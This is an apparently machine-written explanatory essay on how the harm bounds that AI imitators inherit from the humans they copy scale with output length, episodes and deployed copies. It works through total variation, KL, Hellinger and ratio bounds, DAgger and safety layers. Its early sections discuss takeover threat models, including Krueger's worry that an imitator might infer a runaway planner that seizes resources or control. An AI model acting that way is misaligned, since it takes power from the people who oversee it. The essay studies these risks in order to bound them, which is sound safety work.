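# How harm bounds for human imitators scale with output length, number of episodes and number of deployed copies

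## What does an imitator inherit from the human it copies, and when is the bound empty?

In imitation learning, engineers record what a person, the demonstrator, does in many situations and train a model, the imitator, to predict what the person would do next in each one. The model then acts by sampling from its predictions. In behaviour cloning, the simplest version, the model learns only from the recorded actions and has no further access to the person. A large language model that has had only its first round of training is roughly an imitator of this kind. Its demonstrators are the people who wrote its training text, and its actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words it outputs one at a time.

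People rarely do catastrophic things, so a close enough copy of a person should rarely do them either. It is hard to say what counts as close enough, because engineers usually measure closeness per token, while harm happens over whole conversations or tasks, and a company may run thousands of copies of one model through millions of tasks. How much of the human's safety the copies keep at that scale is a question about probabilities, and much of it can be answered with arithmetic.

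### Advocates and doubters

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, *AI Magazine*, 2025) is the most direct defence of the argument. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation and easy to tell from a human. Training pushes the imitator towards "indistinguishability from humans", so its target is safe. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents, which developers train for competence rather than likeness to humans, and to treat imitators separately.

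The paper's argument is informal and doesn't quantify how good the imitation must be. An earlier theorem comes closer to a quantitative guarantee. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe an imitator that hands the decision back to the demonstrator when its best models of the demonstrator disagree. They prove that, outside a small failure probability, an event that is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under this imitator. The proof assumes realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is among the models the learner considers, and they concede that this is infeasible in many contexts.

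*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019), a short blog post, argues that a flexible model that learns to reproduce human decisions should recover something like the planning process behind them, but probably not exactly the right one. In Krueger's example, the human plans over a limited horizon or has a utility function with an upper limit, and the imitator infers a version of the planning without the limit. Such a planner could well pursue resources or control as a means to its ends, where the human would have stopped. Krueger also listed replies to his argument, including that mistakes in the copy may be relatively harmless, and said he was quite uncertain how much the issue matters.

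Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its data. A model that acts like a human in most contexts and like an optimal planner in a few is a cumbersome explanation of a dataset in which nobody planned optimally. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small edit that would turn the model into a better explanation.

One commenter in the thread under Krueger's post made a related argument using a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell the imitator from the human. If the human could seize the AI lab by force but never does, an imitator that seized it would be easy to spot, so an imitator that passes the discriminator's test would not do it. The commenter granted that subtler ways of taking control would need a further argument. Krueger replied that he did not expect indistinguishable imitation to arrive "on a deadline", and that he was concerned with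 the systems people might build in the coming decades. So he mostly doubts that a good copy will be available, and objects much less to the claim that one would be safe.

A different objection concerns the human being copied. Commenting on Cohen and Hutter's paper at the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Matthew agreed with the title but found the argument weak. He wrote that humans have never taken total control because none has ever been able to, which is no evidence about what a human would do with the ability. Another reader replied that most people have little appetite for extreme power and tend to acquire power gradually, and that a good imitator would share both traits. Matthew thought this reply confused what people want with what they can get.

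He is right that nobody has observed the human baseline in situations no human has been in. But his objection concerns the demonstrator, and the question of how a bound weakens with scale arises even when the demonstrator is very good. The discussion from here on therefore assumes that the demonstrator is safe. This assumption can be narrow. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) require only that the trusted human avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

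### A clerk with two possible answers

For example, a payments clerk answers each request with a single token, "approve" or "refuse". A thief has split a fraudulent transfer into two requests, and the money leaves the bank only if the clerk approves both. The human clerk wrongly approves each of these requests 1% of the time, and the imitator does so 2% of the time. For both, the second answer is independent of the first.

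An episode is one complete run from a fresh start, here the pair of requests. In a deployed system it might be a conversation or a whole programming task. The full record of an episode is its trajectory, and the clerk has four possible ones:

| Trajectory | Probability under the human | Probability under the imitator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| approve, approve | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| approve, refuse | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
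| refuse, approve | 0.0099 | 0.0196 |
| refuse, refuse | 0.9801 | 0.9604 |

The harm event is a fixed set of trajectories that count as harmful. Here it contains only the top row. Its probability in one episode is p = 0.0004 under the imitator and p_H = 0.0001 under the human. The human baseline, p_H, is the risk that would remain with a flawless copy.

A copy is one running instance of the imitator. If 1,000 branches each run one copy (N = 1,000) and each copy receives 50 such pairs of requests (E = 50), there are M = N × E = 50,000 episodes. On average, the imitators let 20 thefts through, compared with 5 for human clerks.

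Total variation distance, one of the two measures of closeness that matter most, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any single event. For one answer it is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. For the whole trajectory, the human and the imitator differ most on the event "at least one approval", which has probability 0.0199 under the human and 0.0396 under the imitator, so the distance is 0.0197. The second token nearly doubles the distance, and how useful a guarantee is depends largely on how such per-token errors add up over long outputs.

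The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It has a direction. The forward divergence takes the expectation under the human:

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 0.0031 nats.

The reverse divergence takes the expectation under the imitator and is about 0.0039 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The forward divergence therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.039, while the true distance is 0.01.

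The forward divergence can be small even when the reverse divergence is infinite. Suppose the human clerk never approves a fraudulent request, but the imitator approves 2% of them. The forward divergence is ln(1/0.98), about 0.02 nats. The reverse divergence is infinite, because a single approval would prove that the human was not at the desk. Cohen and colleagues use a pair of distributions of this shape, and they stress that training a model to imitate typically yields only a small forward divergence. A finite reverse divergence would guarantee that whatever is impossible for the human is also impossible for the imitator, but ordinary training does not ensure one.

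### The bound for one episode

The inheritance argument now takes one line:

p ≤ p_H + (total variation distance between the two distributions over whole trajectories).

The bound follows directly from the definition of total variation distance, which is the largest gap in probability over all events. Harm is one of those events, so the gap between p and p_H cannot exceed that distance. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitators that halt when they meet unfamiliar conditions, uses the same step. Its event is "the imitator halts", which is a fixed set of state trajectories. The probability that the expert's trajectory falls in this set can differ between the training and test environments by at most the total variation distance between the expert's trajectory distributions in the two environments.

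For the clerk the inequality is 0.0004 ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0197, so the right side is about fifty times the left. Nobody can tighten the bound in general without knowing more about the imitator, because imitators at the same distance from the human can do different amounts of harm. Suppose the human is perfectly honest and the distance is 0.02. If the imitator differs only by making small talk that the human would have skipped, then p = 0. If it behaves exactly like the human in 98% of episodes and steals in the other 2%, then p = 0.02 and the bound holds with equality.

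Krueger's runaway planner is consistent with this inequality. The planner can take over often only if the trajectory distance is large, but even a small distance allows rare takeovers. The same is true of most of the stories that Cohen and Hutter rebut, in which some subroutine hijacks the imitator. The disagreement is about how large the distance will be in deployment and where the imitator will depart from the human.

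The inequality compares the imitator's policy with the human's in the same environment. If the environment also responds to who is acting, even perfect copying can lead to different events. For example, if customers attempt more fraud when they know the clerk is a machine, an imitator could answer every request as the human would and still lose more money. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda rule this out with a condition they call fairness, which requires an action to have the same effect whether the imitator or the human chose it. They remark that without such a condition it is unclear what imitation would accomplish.

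### Two ways for the bound to be empty

A bound on a probability is vacuous in the absolute sense once it reaches 1, because no probability exceeds 1. A bound based on the distance between trajectory distributions can easily get this large. For example, an imitator might match the human in every respect except that it writes "color" where the human writes "colour". Over a long report about paint, the two distributions hardly overlap, so the total variation distance is close to 1. The right-hand side of the inequality is then about 1 or more, and the bound excludes nothing, even though the imitator is exactly as safe as the human.

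An empty bound is therefore not evidence that p is either high or low. Finding out which requires examining the kind of deviation, testing the system, or using a sharper inequality.

The bound can also be far below 1 and still be uninformative about how the imitator's risk compares with the human's. If p_H is one in a billion and the trajectory distance is one in a thousand, the inequality gives p ≤ 0.001000001. The distance term is a million times p_H, so the bound would still be about 0.001 if the human were a thousand times more careful. The human's care, which was the reason for copying a human, therefore has almost no effect on the bound. The inequality guarantees that the imitator is at most twice as risky as the human only if the distance over the whole trajectory is no larger than p_H, here one in a billion.

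A large relative increase in risk can matter even when the absolute increase is only 0.001, depending on the harm. For a misspelt name, 0.001 is fine. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that a rise from 1% to 2% should worry people much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. In a world that humans mostly run, they reason, people already keep devastating events very rare, so an event's rarity hints at how bad it might be. Their bound on the imitator suits this reasoning because it falls towards zero as p_H does, though only slowly. The total variation bound never falls below the total variation distance, however small p_H is. Other measures, such as Hellinger distance or a cap on the ratio between the two probabilities, give better bounds for rare events.

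There is some evidence that real imitators assign too much probability to behaviour that humans almost never show. Cohen and colleagues had a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to maximise a reward, play the teacher in 256-token conversations, with a higher reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The learner could drift from Mixtral, an openly released language model that served as the imitator, by a total reverse KL divergence of 10 nats per episode in some runs and 20 in others. It drifted towards saying nothing at all. A budget of 10 nats is enough to switch entirely to a behaviour that Mixtral produces about once in 22,000 episodes, since e^10 is about 22,026. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who answers a student with repeated silence.

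That is their judgement rather than a count, and the learner with the smaller budget fell silent only part of the time. They also say that simple behaviours like this are fairly unlikely to appear in ordinary samples from the imitator; it took an optimiser to find them. Silence is also hardly a catastrophe. Still, a small forward divergence permits this pattern, in which an imitator is good on average but assigns too much probability, by some unknown factor, to things people hardly ever do.

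### A perfect copy is not free of risk

Suppose the distance is exactly zero, so that p = p_H. Over M independent episodes the probability of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p_H)^M, which is close to 1 − e^(−M × p_H) when p_H is small.

If p_H is one in a billion and M is one hundred million, the chance of at least one harmful episode is about 9.5%. It rises to 63% at a billion episodes and exceeds 99.99% at ten billion. A million copies running a thousand episodes each would produce a billion episodes. One person doing ten episodes a day would need about 274,000 years to do as many.

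A billion episodes by the human would carry the same 63% risk, so better imitation does not lower it. But nobody could ever obtain a billion episodes from one human, so a failure too rare for any employer to notice in a lifetime becomes likely in deployment. The one-in-a-billion rate is only an illustration. For the extinction scenario that Cohen and Hutter discuss, the true baseline may be far smaller or, if Matthew is right, unknown. The 63% also depends on the episodes being independent. If failures cluster, the chance of at least one is lower, but the expected number of harms over the billion episodes is still one.

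## How does a small error per token add up over one output?

The inequality for one episode uses the distance between distributions over whole trajectories, but training controls the error on single tokens. In the clerk example, an error of 0.01 on each of two tokens gave a distance of 0.0197 over the pair. In general, T tokens with an average error of ε give a trajectory distance of at most Tε. The proof also shows why a well-known result about imitation learning has T² where this one has T.

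### Running the human and the imitator side by side

The proof uses a coupling, which means drawing two random things jointly to compare them, without changing the distribution of either. The human and the imitator start on the same prompt, and at each step each has a probability distribution over the next token. For every possible token, we take the smaller of its two probabilities. These sum to 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions. With probability 1 − d, we draw one token from this shared part and give it to both. With probability d, we draw a token for each from what is left of its own distribution after removing the shared part. Each still follows its own distribution overall, and no other joint draw would make them agree more often.

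For the clerk, the shared part is 0.01 for "approve" and 0.98 for "refuse", or 0.99 in total. In the remaining 1% of cases the human refuses and the imitator approves.

Now let them run for T steps. Until they first disagree, they have written the same text, so it is a text that the human produced. The per-token error ε is an average over exactly such texts. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most the average error at step t, and adding up the steps gives at most Tε for the chance of any disagreement. If they never disagree, the two trajectories are identical, and the imitator does harm only if the human does. So

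p ≤ p_H + Tε.

If a user or a software tool also contributes text, the proof gives both runs the same reply as long as their histories match. It can do this because of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's fairness condition, under which an action has the same effect whoever chose it.

The argument assumes nothing about how the imitator behaves after the first disagreement. By then it may be continuing a text that no human would have written, and ε gives no information about its behavior there. The bound therefore assumes the worst and counts the whole episode as a failure if any disagreement occurs.

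There is a sharper form when ε caps the error at every history the human can produce, and not only on average. The chance that the two agree at all T steps is then at least (1 − ε)^T, so

p ≤ p_H + 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

The sharper formula, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, is a valid bound only if the error is at most ε at every token, not just on average. An imitator that copies perfectly except at token 500 of 1,000, which it always gets wrong, has an average error of 0.001 but is certain to disagree with the human. The linear bound, nε, correctly allows for a disagreement probability of 1, whereas the sharper formula would give 63%.

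With an error of one in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001), the two forms give these limits on the extra harm:

| Tokens per episode, T | Tε | 1 − (1 − ε)^T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |

At 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, the linear bound and the sharper one hardly differ. At 100,000 tokens, roughly a novel, the linear bound is vacuous, but the sharper one still guarantees that the imitator matches the human throughout in about 37% of episodes. At a million tokens, this falls to about one episode in 22,000. Both bounds become weak around T = 1/ε, so an engineer who wants outputs ten times as long must make the error per token ten times smaller to keep the same bound.

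### One imitator that reaches the bound and one that is harmless

The sharper bound is the best possible from ε alone. Suppose one token deletes a database and the human never emits it. An imitator emits it with probability ε at each step and otherwise samples exactly as the human would. The imitator's distance from the human is then ε at every step, and the human's probability of harm is zero. The probability that the imitator emits the token at least once in an episode of T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which equals the sharper bound. Every number in the right-hand column above is therefore the true harm rate of some possible imitator.

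The linear bound can hold with equality too. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens, the last of which decides whether to send a payment. It matches the human on the first 999, but at the last one it has a 1% chance of sending a payment that the human would always have refused. Averaging over the episode divides this error by T, so ε is 0.00001, and multiplying by T recovers the probability of harm, p = Tε = 0.01. This is probably the more realistic of the two cases, since in many tasks a few tokens determine the decisions and the rest are routine.

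If an extra space replaces the deletion token, and neither the imitator nor anything downstream reacts to the space, the per-token error and the trajectory distance stay the same, but p = p_H at any length, as with the imitator that wrote "color" for "colour". Telling the two imitators apart requires more information than ε and T, such as which tokens differ or what the differences lead to. Other measures of closeness, including KL divergence, provide some further information.

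### Where the factor T² comes from

Many people in machine learning have heard that the errors of imitators compound quadratically. The claim goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who derived a bound for ordinary supervised imitation that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. If the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, in the situations that the expert encounters, then

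learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. The learner makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it then fails at every later step, that error accounts for T − t + 1 failed steps. Multiplying the probability by the number of failed steps and summing over t gives a total of at most T or T²ε, whichever is smaller. They also extend the bound, up to a constant factor, to experts who choose their actions probabilistically, with ε as a total variation distance, so it covers text.

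With ε = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, the learner has about a 1% chance of going wrong, and on average about 500 steps are left when it does. The expected extra loss is therefore about 5, within the limit of T²ε = 10.

This is the same coupling argument, but it measures failure differently. In both cases, the chance of leaving the human's path is at most Tε. Ross and Bagnell count the loss at every step after the mistake, so one failure can add as much as T, which gives a bound of T × Tε = T²ε. A harm event either happens or does not, so it counts as at most 1 however long the episode continues, and its bound stays linear. Both bounds become vacuous at the same length, because an episode's total loss can never exceed T, and T²ε reaches T exactly when Tε reaches 1.

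The quadratic bound is the right one for harm that accumulates, for example when an agent exposes another customer's record at every step after it goes wrong. The probability that it exposes any record at all grows at most linearly with T, so the quadratic result doesn't imply that the probability of a catastrophe grows with T².

### A learner that never recovers

Ross and Bagnell supported their bound with an example in which the learner's total cost is (1 − εT) times the expert's cost, plus T²ε. This can be read as an average over two outcomes. With probability εT the learner goes wrong and incurs the full cost of 1 at all T steps, and otherwise its cost is the same as the expert's.

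A game in a set of lecture notes, Vodrahalli (2017), *Imitation Learning*, shows how one mistake can lead to many more. In each round, the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. In the first round, the correct button matches the picture. After that, the correct button is the same as the previous correct answer if the picture shows 0, and the opposite if it shows 1. (The notes define the rule by the button the learner actually pressed, but the argument only works if it refers to the previous correct answer.) An expert who never errs can go by their own last press. A learner that copies this habit does well until its first mistake. It then applies the right rule to a wrong input and gets every round wrong until a second mistake makes its answers correct again. The demonstrations contain no mistakes, so the learner has never seen how to recover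 from one.

If the learner slips with probability ε each round, it is wrong in round t with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Summing this over T rounds gives the expected number of wrong presses, a formula that Ross and colleagues attribute to Kääriäinen (2006), who had found the same quadratic growth in a sequence prediction problem. For ε = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, the average is about 5 wrong presses per run, but about 99% of runs have none and the rest average about 500. At 100,000 rounds the expected number is about 28,400. The expected total grows quadratically at first, but if all that matters is whether a wrong press ever happens, the risk is 1% at 1,000 rounds and 63% at 100,000, as in the table above.

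Ross and Bagnell's example shows that a learner with error ε could do this badly, but not that training would produce such a learner. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly in that example after a single demonstration. They therefore studied the best possible learner in the worst possible environment, and found that the T² remains. With n demonstrated episodes and S possible situations, the learner does worse than the expert by an expected amount at least of the order of S × T²/n, even if it can question the expert during those episodes. This is because some situations never come up in the episodes, so the learner has to guess in them, and in some environments a wrong guess is ruinous. If the learner knows in advance how every action changes the situation, one of their algorithms reduces the growth to T^1.5.

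In robotics, errors can grow even faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when error is measured by the worst single step rather than the sum over steps, a measure that resembles a single harm event. The result is consistent with the linear bound, because closeness means something different for a steering angle than for a token. Two controllers whose steering angles always differ by a thousandth of a degree never choose the same action, so the total variation distance between them is 1 at every step and the coupling argument gives no useful bound. Tokens come from a finite list, so two policies can choose exactly the same one nearly all the time.

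### DAgger and the ability to recover

One remedy for the problem in the button game is to let the human show the learner what to do after a mistake. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts like behaviour cloning, by training a policy on recordings of the expert. Then the policy acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. At the end they keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

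At first, the expert may act in place of the learner at each step with some probability β. The proof requires a bound on how much this changes the situations the learner encounters. The same reasoning as in the sharper coupling bound shows that the distance between the distributions of situations with and without the expert's help is at most 1 − (1 − β)^T.

Seeing the learner's own situations does not remove the T² by itself. The other ingredient is recoverability, which Ross and colleagues express as a number u. Suppose the learner takes one action that the expert would not have taken, and the expert does everything afterwards. Then u is the most that this one action can add to the total cost. If ε is now the error in situations that the learner itself reaches,

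learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε.

The proof compares a series of mixed runs, in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Each run switches one more step from the expert to the learner. The switch matters only if the two choose differently at that step, and then it adds at most u to the total loss. Going from the all-expert run to the all-learner run takes T switches.

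If a driver can always straighten the car within five steps, u is about 5, and with ε = 0.00001 and T = 1,000 the extra cost is at most 0.05. If a single error can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T. Rajaraman and colleagues make no assumption about recovery, which is why querying the expert doesn't help in their worst case.

For a single harm event, let u be the most that one deviating token can add to the probability of harm if the human writes everything after it. Since u is at most 1, the same proof gives p ≤ p_H + uTε, again with ε measured on the imitator's own histories. For an email draft that the human would then correct, u might be one in a thousand, which makes the error term a thousand times smaller than with u = 1. But u is a maximum over all available actions, so if the agent can at any point send money that nobody can get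 back, u is close to 1 and accounting for recoverability barely improves the bound.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game where the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A human supplied the steering for laps of about 1,000 data points each. A controller trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were all similar and never included a kart in trouble. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that gradually replaces the expert with learned policies, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

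In Super Mario Bros. the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up pressed against obstacles, where it had no example to follow. A player trained with DAgger reached those positions during training and learned to get out of them.

Fifteen or twenty rounds are far fewer than the theoretical guarantee requires. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it requires on the order of uT rounds even with unlimited data in each round, and on the order of u²T² with a fixed number of runs per round. For an output of 100,000 tokens, even the smaller figure is roughly 100,000 rounds of human labelling, though these numbers are sufficient and fewer rounds may be enough. *A Note on Sample Complexity of Interactive Imitation Learning with Log Loss* (2024) describes a version of DAgger that takes one sample per round and outperforms behaviour cloning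 when the expert labels individual situations, at least if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

Even with more labels, the ε in DAgger's guarantee cannot fall below the error of the best policy the learner can represent. For example, a robot with poorer eyesight than its teacher will make some mistakes however long it trains. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies such learners and concludes that they must interact with the environment, because recordings of the expert are not enough.

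### When a safety filter leaves the imitator stranded

A developer who distrusts an imitator might filter its output, replacing unsafe actions with safe ones. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) studied such a filter, which they call a safety layer, for programs that imitate car drivers. They examined what happens when the developer trains the imitator without the layer and adds it only at test time.

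In the paper's example, a human driver always keeps the same distance from the car in front. The imitator does too, except that with a small probability δ per step it accelerates. Its momentum then carries it dangerously close to the other car, and it drops back, as it learned to do in training. When the safety layer is added, it blocks this dangerous approach after the imitator accelerates, and the only safe action left is to swerve onto the side strip. The imitator never visited the side strip in training and did not learn how to leave it, so it stays there for the rest of the episode.

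Suppose each step away from the human's position has a cost of 1, with δ = 0.00001 and T = 1,000. Without the layer, the imitator spends about 0.03 steps out of position on average. With the layer, it spends about 5, the same as the learner that never recovers and for the same reason. The chance of being on the side strip by step t is roughly tδ, and the sum of these chances grows with T².

Geiger and Straehle's theorem generalises this. Their ε is also a total variation distance, but it compares the shares of time that the human and the imitator spend on each combination of situation and action, when the imitator is trained and run without the layer. If the layer is added only at test time, they prove that the extra cost in the example is at least a constant times the smaller of εT² and T. In any environment that meets their assumptions, the extra cost is at most (4ε/ν)T², where ν is the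 smallest share of time that the human spends in any situation they visit. If the imitator is trained with the layer, an error of ε gives an extra cost of at most 2εT.

The lower bound agrees with the arithmetic above. The upper bound is of little use for language, because a situation is the entire text so far and almost every long text is unique, so ν is close to zero. The cost in the theorem also measures unlikeness to the human, not collisions, so it can count against the car on the side strip even though that car is perfectly safe by the layer's own standard.

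Geiger and Straehle assume that the layer changes only actions that the human never takes. Such a layer cannot increase the imitator's per-token distance from the human on the human's own histories, so the harm bound p ≤ p_H + Tε still holds. However, p itself can rise within that bound if the layer's designers did not think of the harm. For example, a filter that blocks a forbidden command might stop a coding agent halfway through moving a database and leave the data in a state that neither the agent nor any demonstrator has ever had to repair.

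On recordings of real motorway traffic, training an imitator with the safety layer worked only slightly better than adding the layer afterwards. Imitators without the layer crashed or left the road in 11% to 13% of runs, depending on the type of model. Imitators with the layer never crashed, whether or not they had trained with it. Training with the layer brought the simulated car slightly closer to where the human driver ended up, with an average final error of 1.68 to 1.77, compared with 1.72 to 1.78 when the layer was added afterwards. Geiger and Straehle call the gap "rather narrow", but they measured it over four seconds of driving, which leaves little time for a stranded car to fall behind.

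## How much does the choice of distance change the bound?

The bound Tε uses the total variation distance at each token, but developers train language models to lower the forward KL divergence, by giving a high probability to the token the human wrote. There are several ways to convert a KL divergence into a harm bound, and for the same imitator the loosest gives a bound about seven hundred times higher than the tightest.

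Suppose the forward KL divergence averages κ = 0.000001 nats per token and the imitator writes T = 10,000 tokens per episode, perhaps ten or twenty pages of text. These round figures are illustrative, not measurements of a real model.

### Add first, convert once

Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance at each token to √(κ/2), which is 0.000707 here. If the divergence varies from token to token, the same limit holds for the average distance, because the square root is concave. The coupling argument multiplies this limit by 10,000, which gives a vacuous bound of 7.07.

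It is better to add up the KL divergences before converting. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the human's probability and the imitator's is a sum with one term per token. Averaging this sum over the trajectories that the human produces gives the chain rule:

K = κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_T = Tκ = 0.01 nats.

The chain rule is exact, no matter how strongly later tokens depend on earlier ones. Text from a user or a software tool adds nothing to K, because it has the same probability in both runs. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the total, gives √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.071, so p ≤ p_H + 0.071.

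The second calculation improves on the first by a factor of √T, which is 100 here. To see why, suppose that at every step the human writes "but" or "however" with equal probability, while the imitator writes "but" 50.07% of the time. This preference amounts to a millionth of a nat per step. Over 10,000 choices the imitator writes "but" about 7 extra times on average, but the count has a standard deviation of 50 for both writers. Counting the words therefore barely helps to tell the writers apart, and the true total variation distance over the whole text is about 0.056. In the coupled runs, though, the human and the imitator disagree at least once in more than 99.9% of episodes, and each of those episodes counts as a failure in the coupling argument.

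### Harms that the human rarely or never commits

Pinsker's inequality gives a single bound that holds for every event, including events that happen about half the time, such as writing "but" more than 5,000 times. A given KL divergence allows the largest shifts in probability for events like these. A careful human rarely does serious harm, and for rare events the same divergence gives a tighter limit.

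To derive it, sort all trajectories into two bins, harmful and harmless. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, since knowing only the bin is less informative than reading the text. The divergence between the two-bin distributions is therefore at most K:

p_H × ln(p_H/p) + (1 − p_H) × ln((1 − p_H)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

If the human never commits the harm, p_H is zero and only ln(1/(1 − p)) remains on the left. Then

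p ≤ 1 − e^(−K),

which is about 0.00995, a seventh of the limit from Pinsker's inequality. Nobody can improve this limit using the forward KL divergence alone. The database-deleting imitator reaches it, with κ = 0.000001 if its chance of deletion is one in a million per token.

For a human who does sometimes commit the harm, hold p fixed and treat the left side of the two-bin inequality as a function of p_H. At p_H = p the function and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative is 1/(p_H(1 − p_H)), which is at least 1/p whenever p_H is no larger than p. The left side is therefore at least (p − p_H)²/(2p), so

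(p − p_H)² ≤ 2pK.

This is a quadratic inequality in √p. Solving it gives p ≤ p_H + K + √(K² + 2p_H K), and splitting the square root into two gives the simpler form

p ≤ p_H + √(2p_H K) + 2K.

The simplification loosens the bound by up to a factor of two. When p_H = 0, the simplified bound is 0.02, while the exact limit is just under 0.01.

### Hellinger distance

Comparing square roots of probabilities gives a similar bound. The squared Hellinger distance D² is the sum, over all trajectories, of the squared difference between the square roots of the human's and the imitator's probabilities. For continuous outcomes, the sum becomes an integral over densities. D² lies between 0 and 2.

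The harm bound is the triangle inequality from geometry. List the square roots of the imitator's probabilities for all the harmful trajectories as one long vector, and do the same for the human. The squares of the entries add up to the probability of harm, so the two vectors have lengths √p and √p_H. The distance between them is at most D, because D also counts the differences on harmless trajectories. Hence

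√p ≤ √p_H + D.

Squaring gives p ≤ p_H + 2D√p_H + D². D² is never larger than the forward KL divergence, which follows from the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, so in the example D is at most 0.1. The table below gives the limits on p that follow from K = 0.01:

| Human baseline, p_H | Pinsker, applied once | Forward KL, rare-event form | Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
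| One in a billion | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.271 | 0.283 | 0.299 |

For an event as common as the one in the last row, Pinsker's inequality gives the best of the three limits.

Hellinger distance also has an advantage when the imitator never makes a mistake that the human occasionally makes. If the human makes a certain typing error once in a million tokens and the imitator never does, the forward KL divergence is infinite, because a single such error would prove that the human was writing. The KL bounds then place no limit on harm, while D² over 10,000 tokens is only about 0.01. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure the distance between whole trajectories in this way. They explain that Hellinger distance lets them prove guarantees for ordinary training even though its loss has no upper limit, and stress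 that their bound depends on the square of the distance. The bound here also depends on the square when the human never commits the harm, so a distance of 0.1 allows a harm probability of at most 0.01.

Squared Hellinger distance grows at most linearly with output length, although it doesn't add exactly across tokens as KL divergence does. If D² for the next token is at most d² after every history, each token multiplies the overlap between the two trajectory distributions by at least 1 − d²/2, and the total D² over T tokens is at most Td².

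None of the limits in the table falls below about K, however careful the human is, because a forward KL divergence of K always allows the imitator to do something forbidden in a fraction K of its episodes. For the bound to shrink along with p_H, the measure of closeness must penalise the imitator for doing what the human would not.

### Reverse KL divergence

The reverse divergence, which averages over what the imitator writes, is such a measure. If K now stands for the reverse divergence over the episode, the two-bin inequality becomes

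p × ln(p/p_H) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p_H)) ≤ K.

The terms p ln p and (1 − p) ln(1 − p) together are never below −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − p_H) is never negative. What is left is p × ln(1/p_H) ≤ K + ln 2, so

p ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p_H).

With K = 0.01 and a baseline of one in a billion, the formula gives a limit of 0.034. This is looser than the 0.010 from the forward divergence only because ln 2 is a crude allowance when K is small. Solving the two-bin inequality numerically gives about 0.0008. The formula's limit falls towards zero with p_H, but only logarithmically, so lowering the human's harm rate from one in a billion to one in a billion billion halves the limit.

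The formula is more useful for large divergences. It becomes vacuous once K reaches ln(1/p_H) − ln 2, which is about 20 nats for a baseline of one in a billion. The threshold is lower for more common behaviours, which is why a budget of 10 nats allowed the drift towards silence that Cohen and colleagues observed.

A finite reverse divergence is a stronger requirement than a finite forward one, since it rules out any output that is impossible for the human. Ordinary language models fail this requirement, at least in theory, because their last layer gives every token a positive probability. If there is one token that the human would never write at some point in the text, the reverse divergence is infinite.

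If every human action has a nonzero probability, the reverse divergence is finite, but its size depends on how small the human's probabilities are. Suppose the human would delete the database with probability 10^(−15) per token and the imitator with probability 10^(−6). The reverse divergence per token is then about 20 times the forward one, and a more careful human would make the reverse divergence even larger. It also can't be measured from recordings, because engineers would need the human's probability for text that the imitator wrote, and a person can't report that a reply had a chance of 10^(−15). Engineers can estimate the forward divergence from the imitator's probabilities for text that the human wrote, though they also need to know how unpredictable the human is.

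### Capping the ratio at every token

A ratio bound is stricter still. Suppose that after every history the imitator gives each possible next token at most e^c times the human's probability. A trajectory's probability is a product over tokens, so the imitator produces any given trajectory at most e^(Tc) times as often as the human. Adding up the harmful trajectories gives

p ≤ e^(Tc) × p_H.

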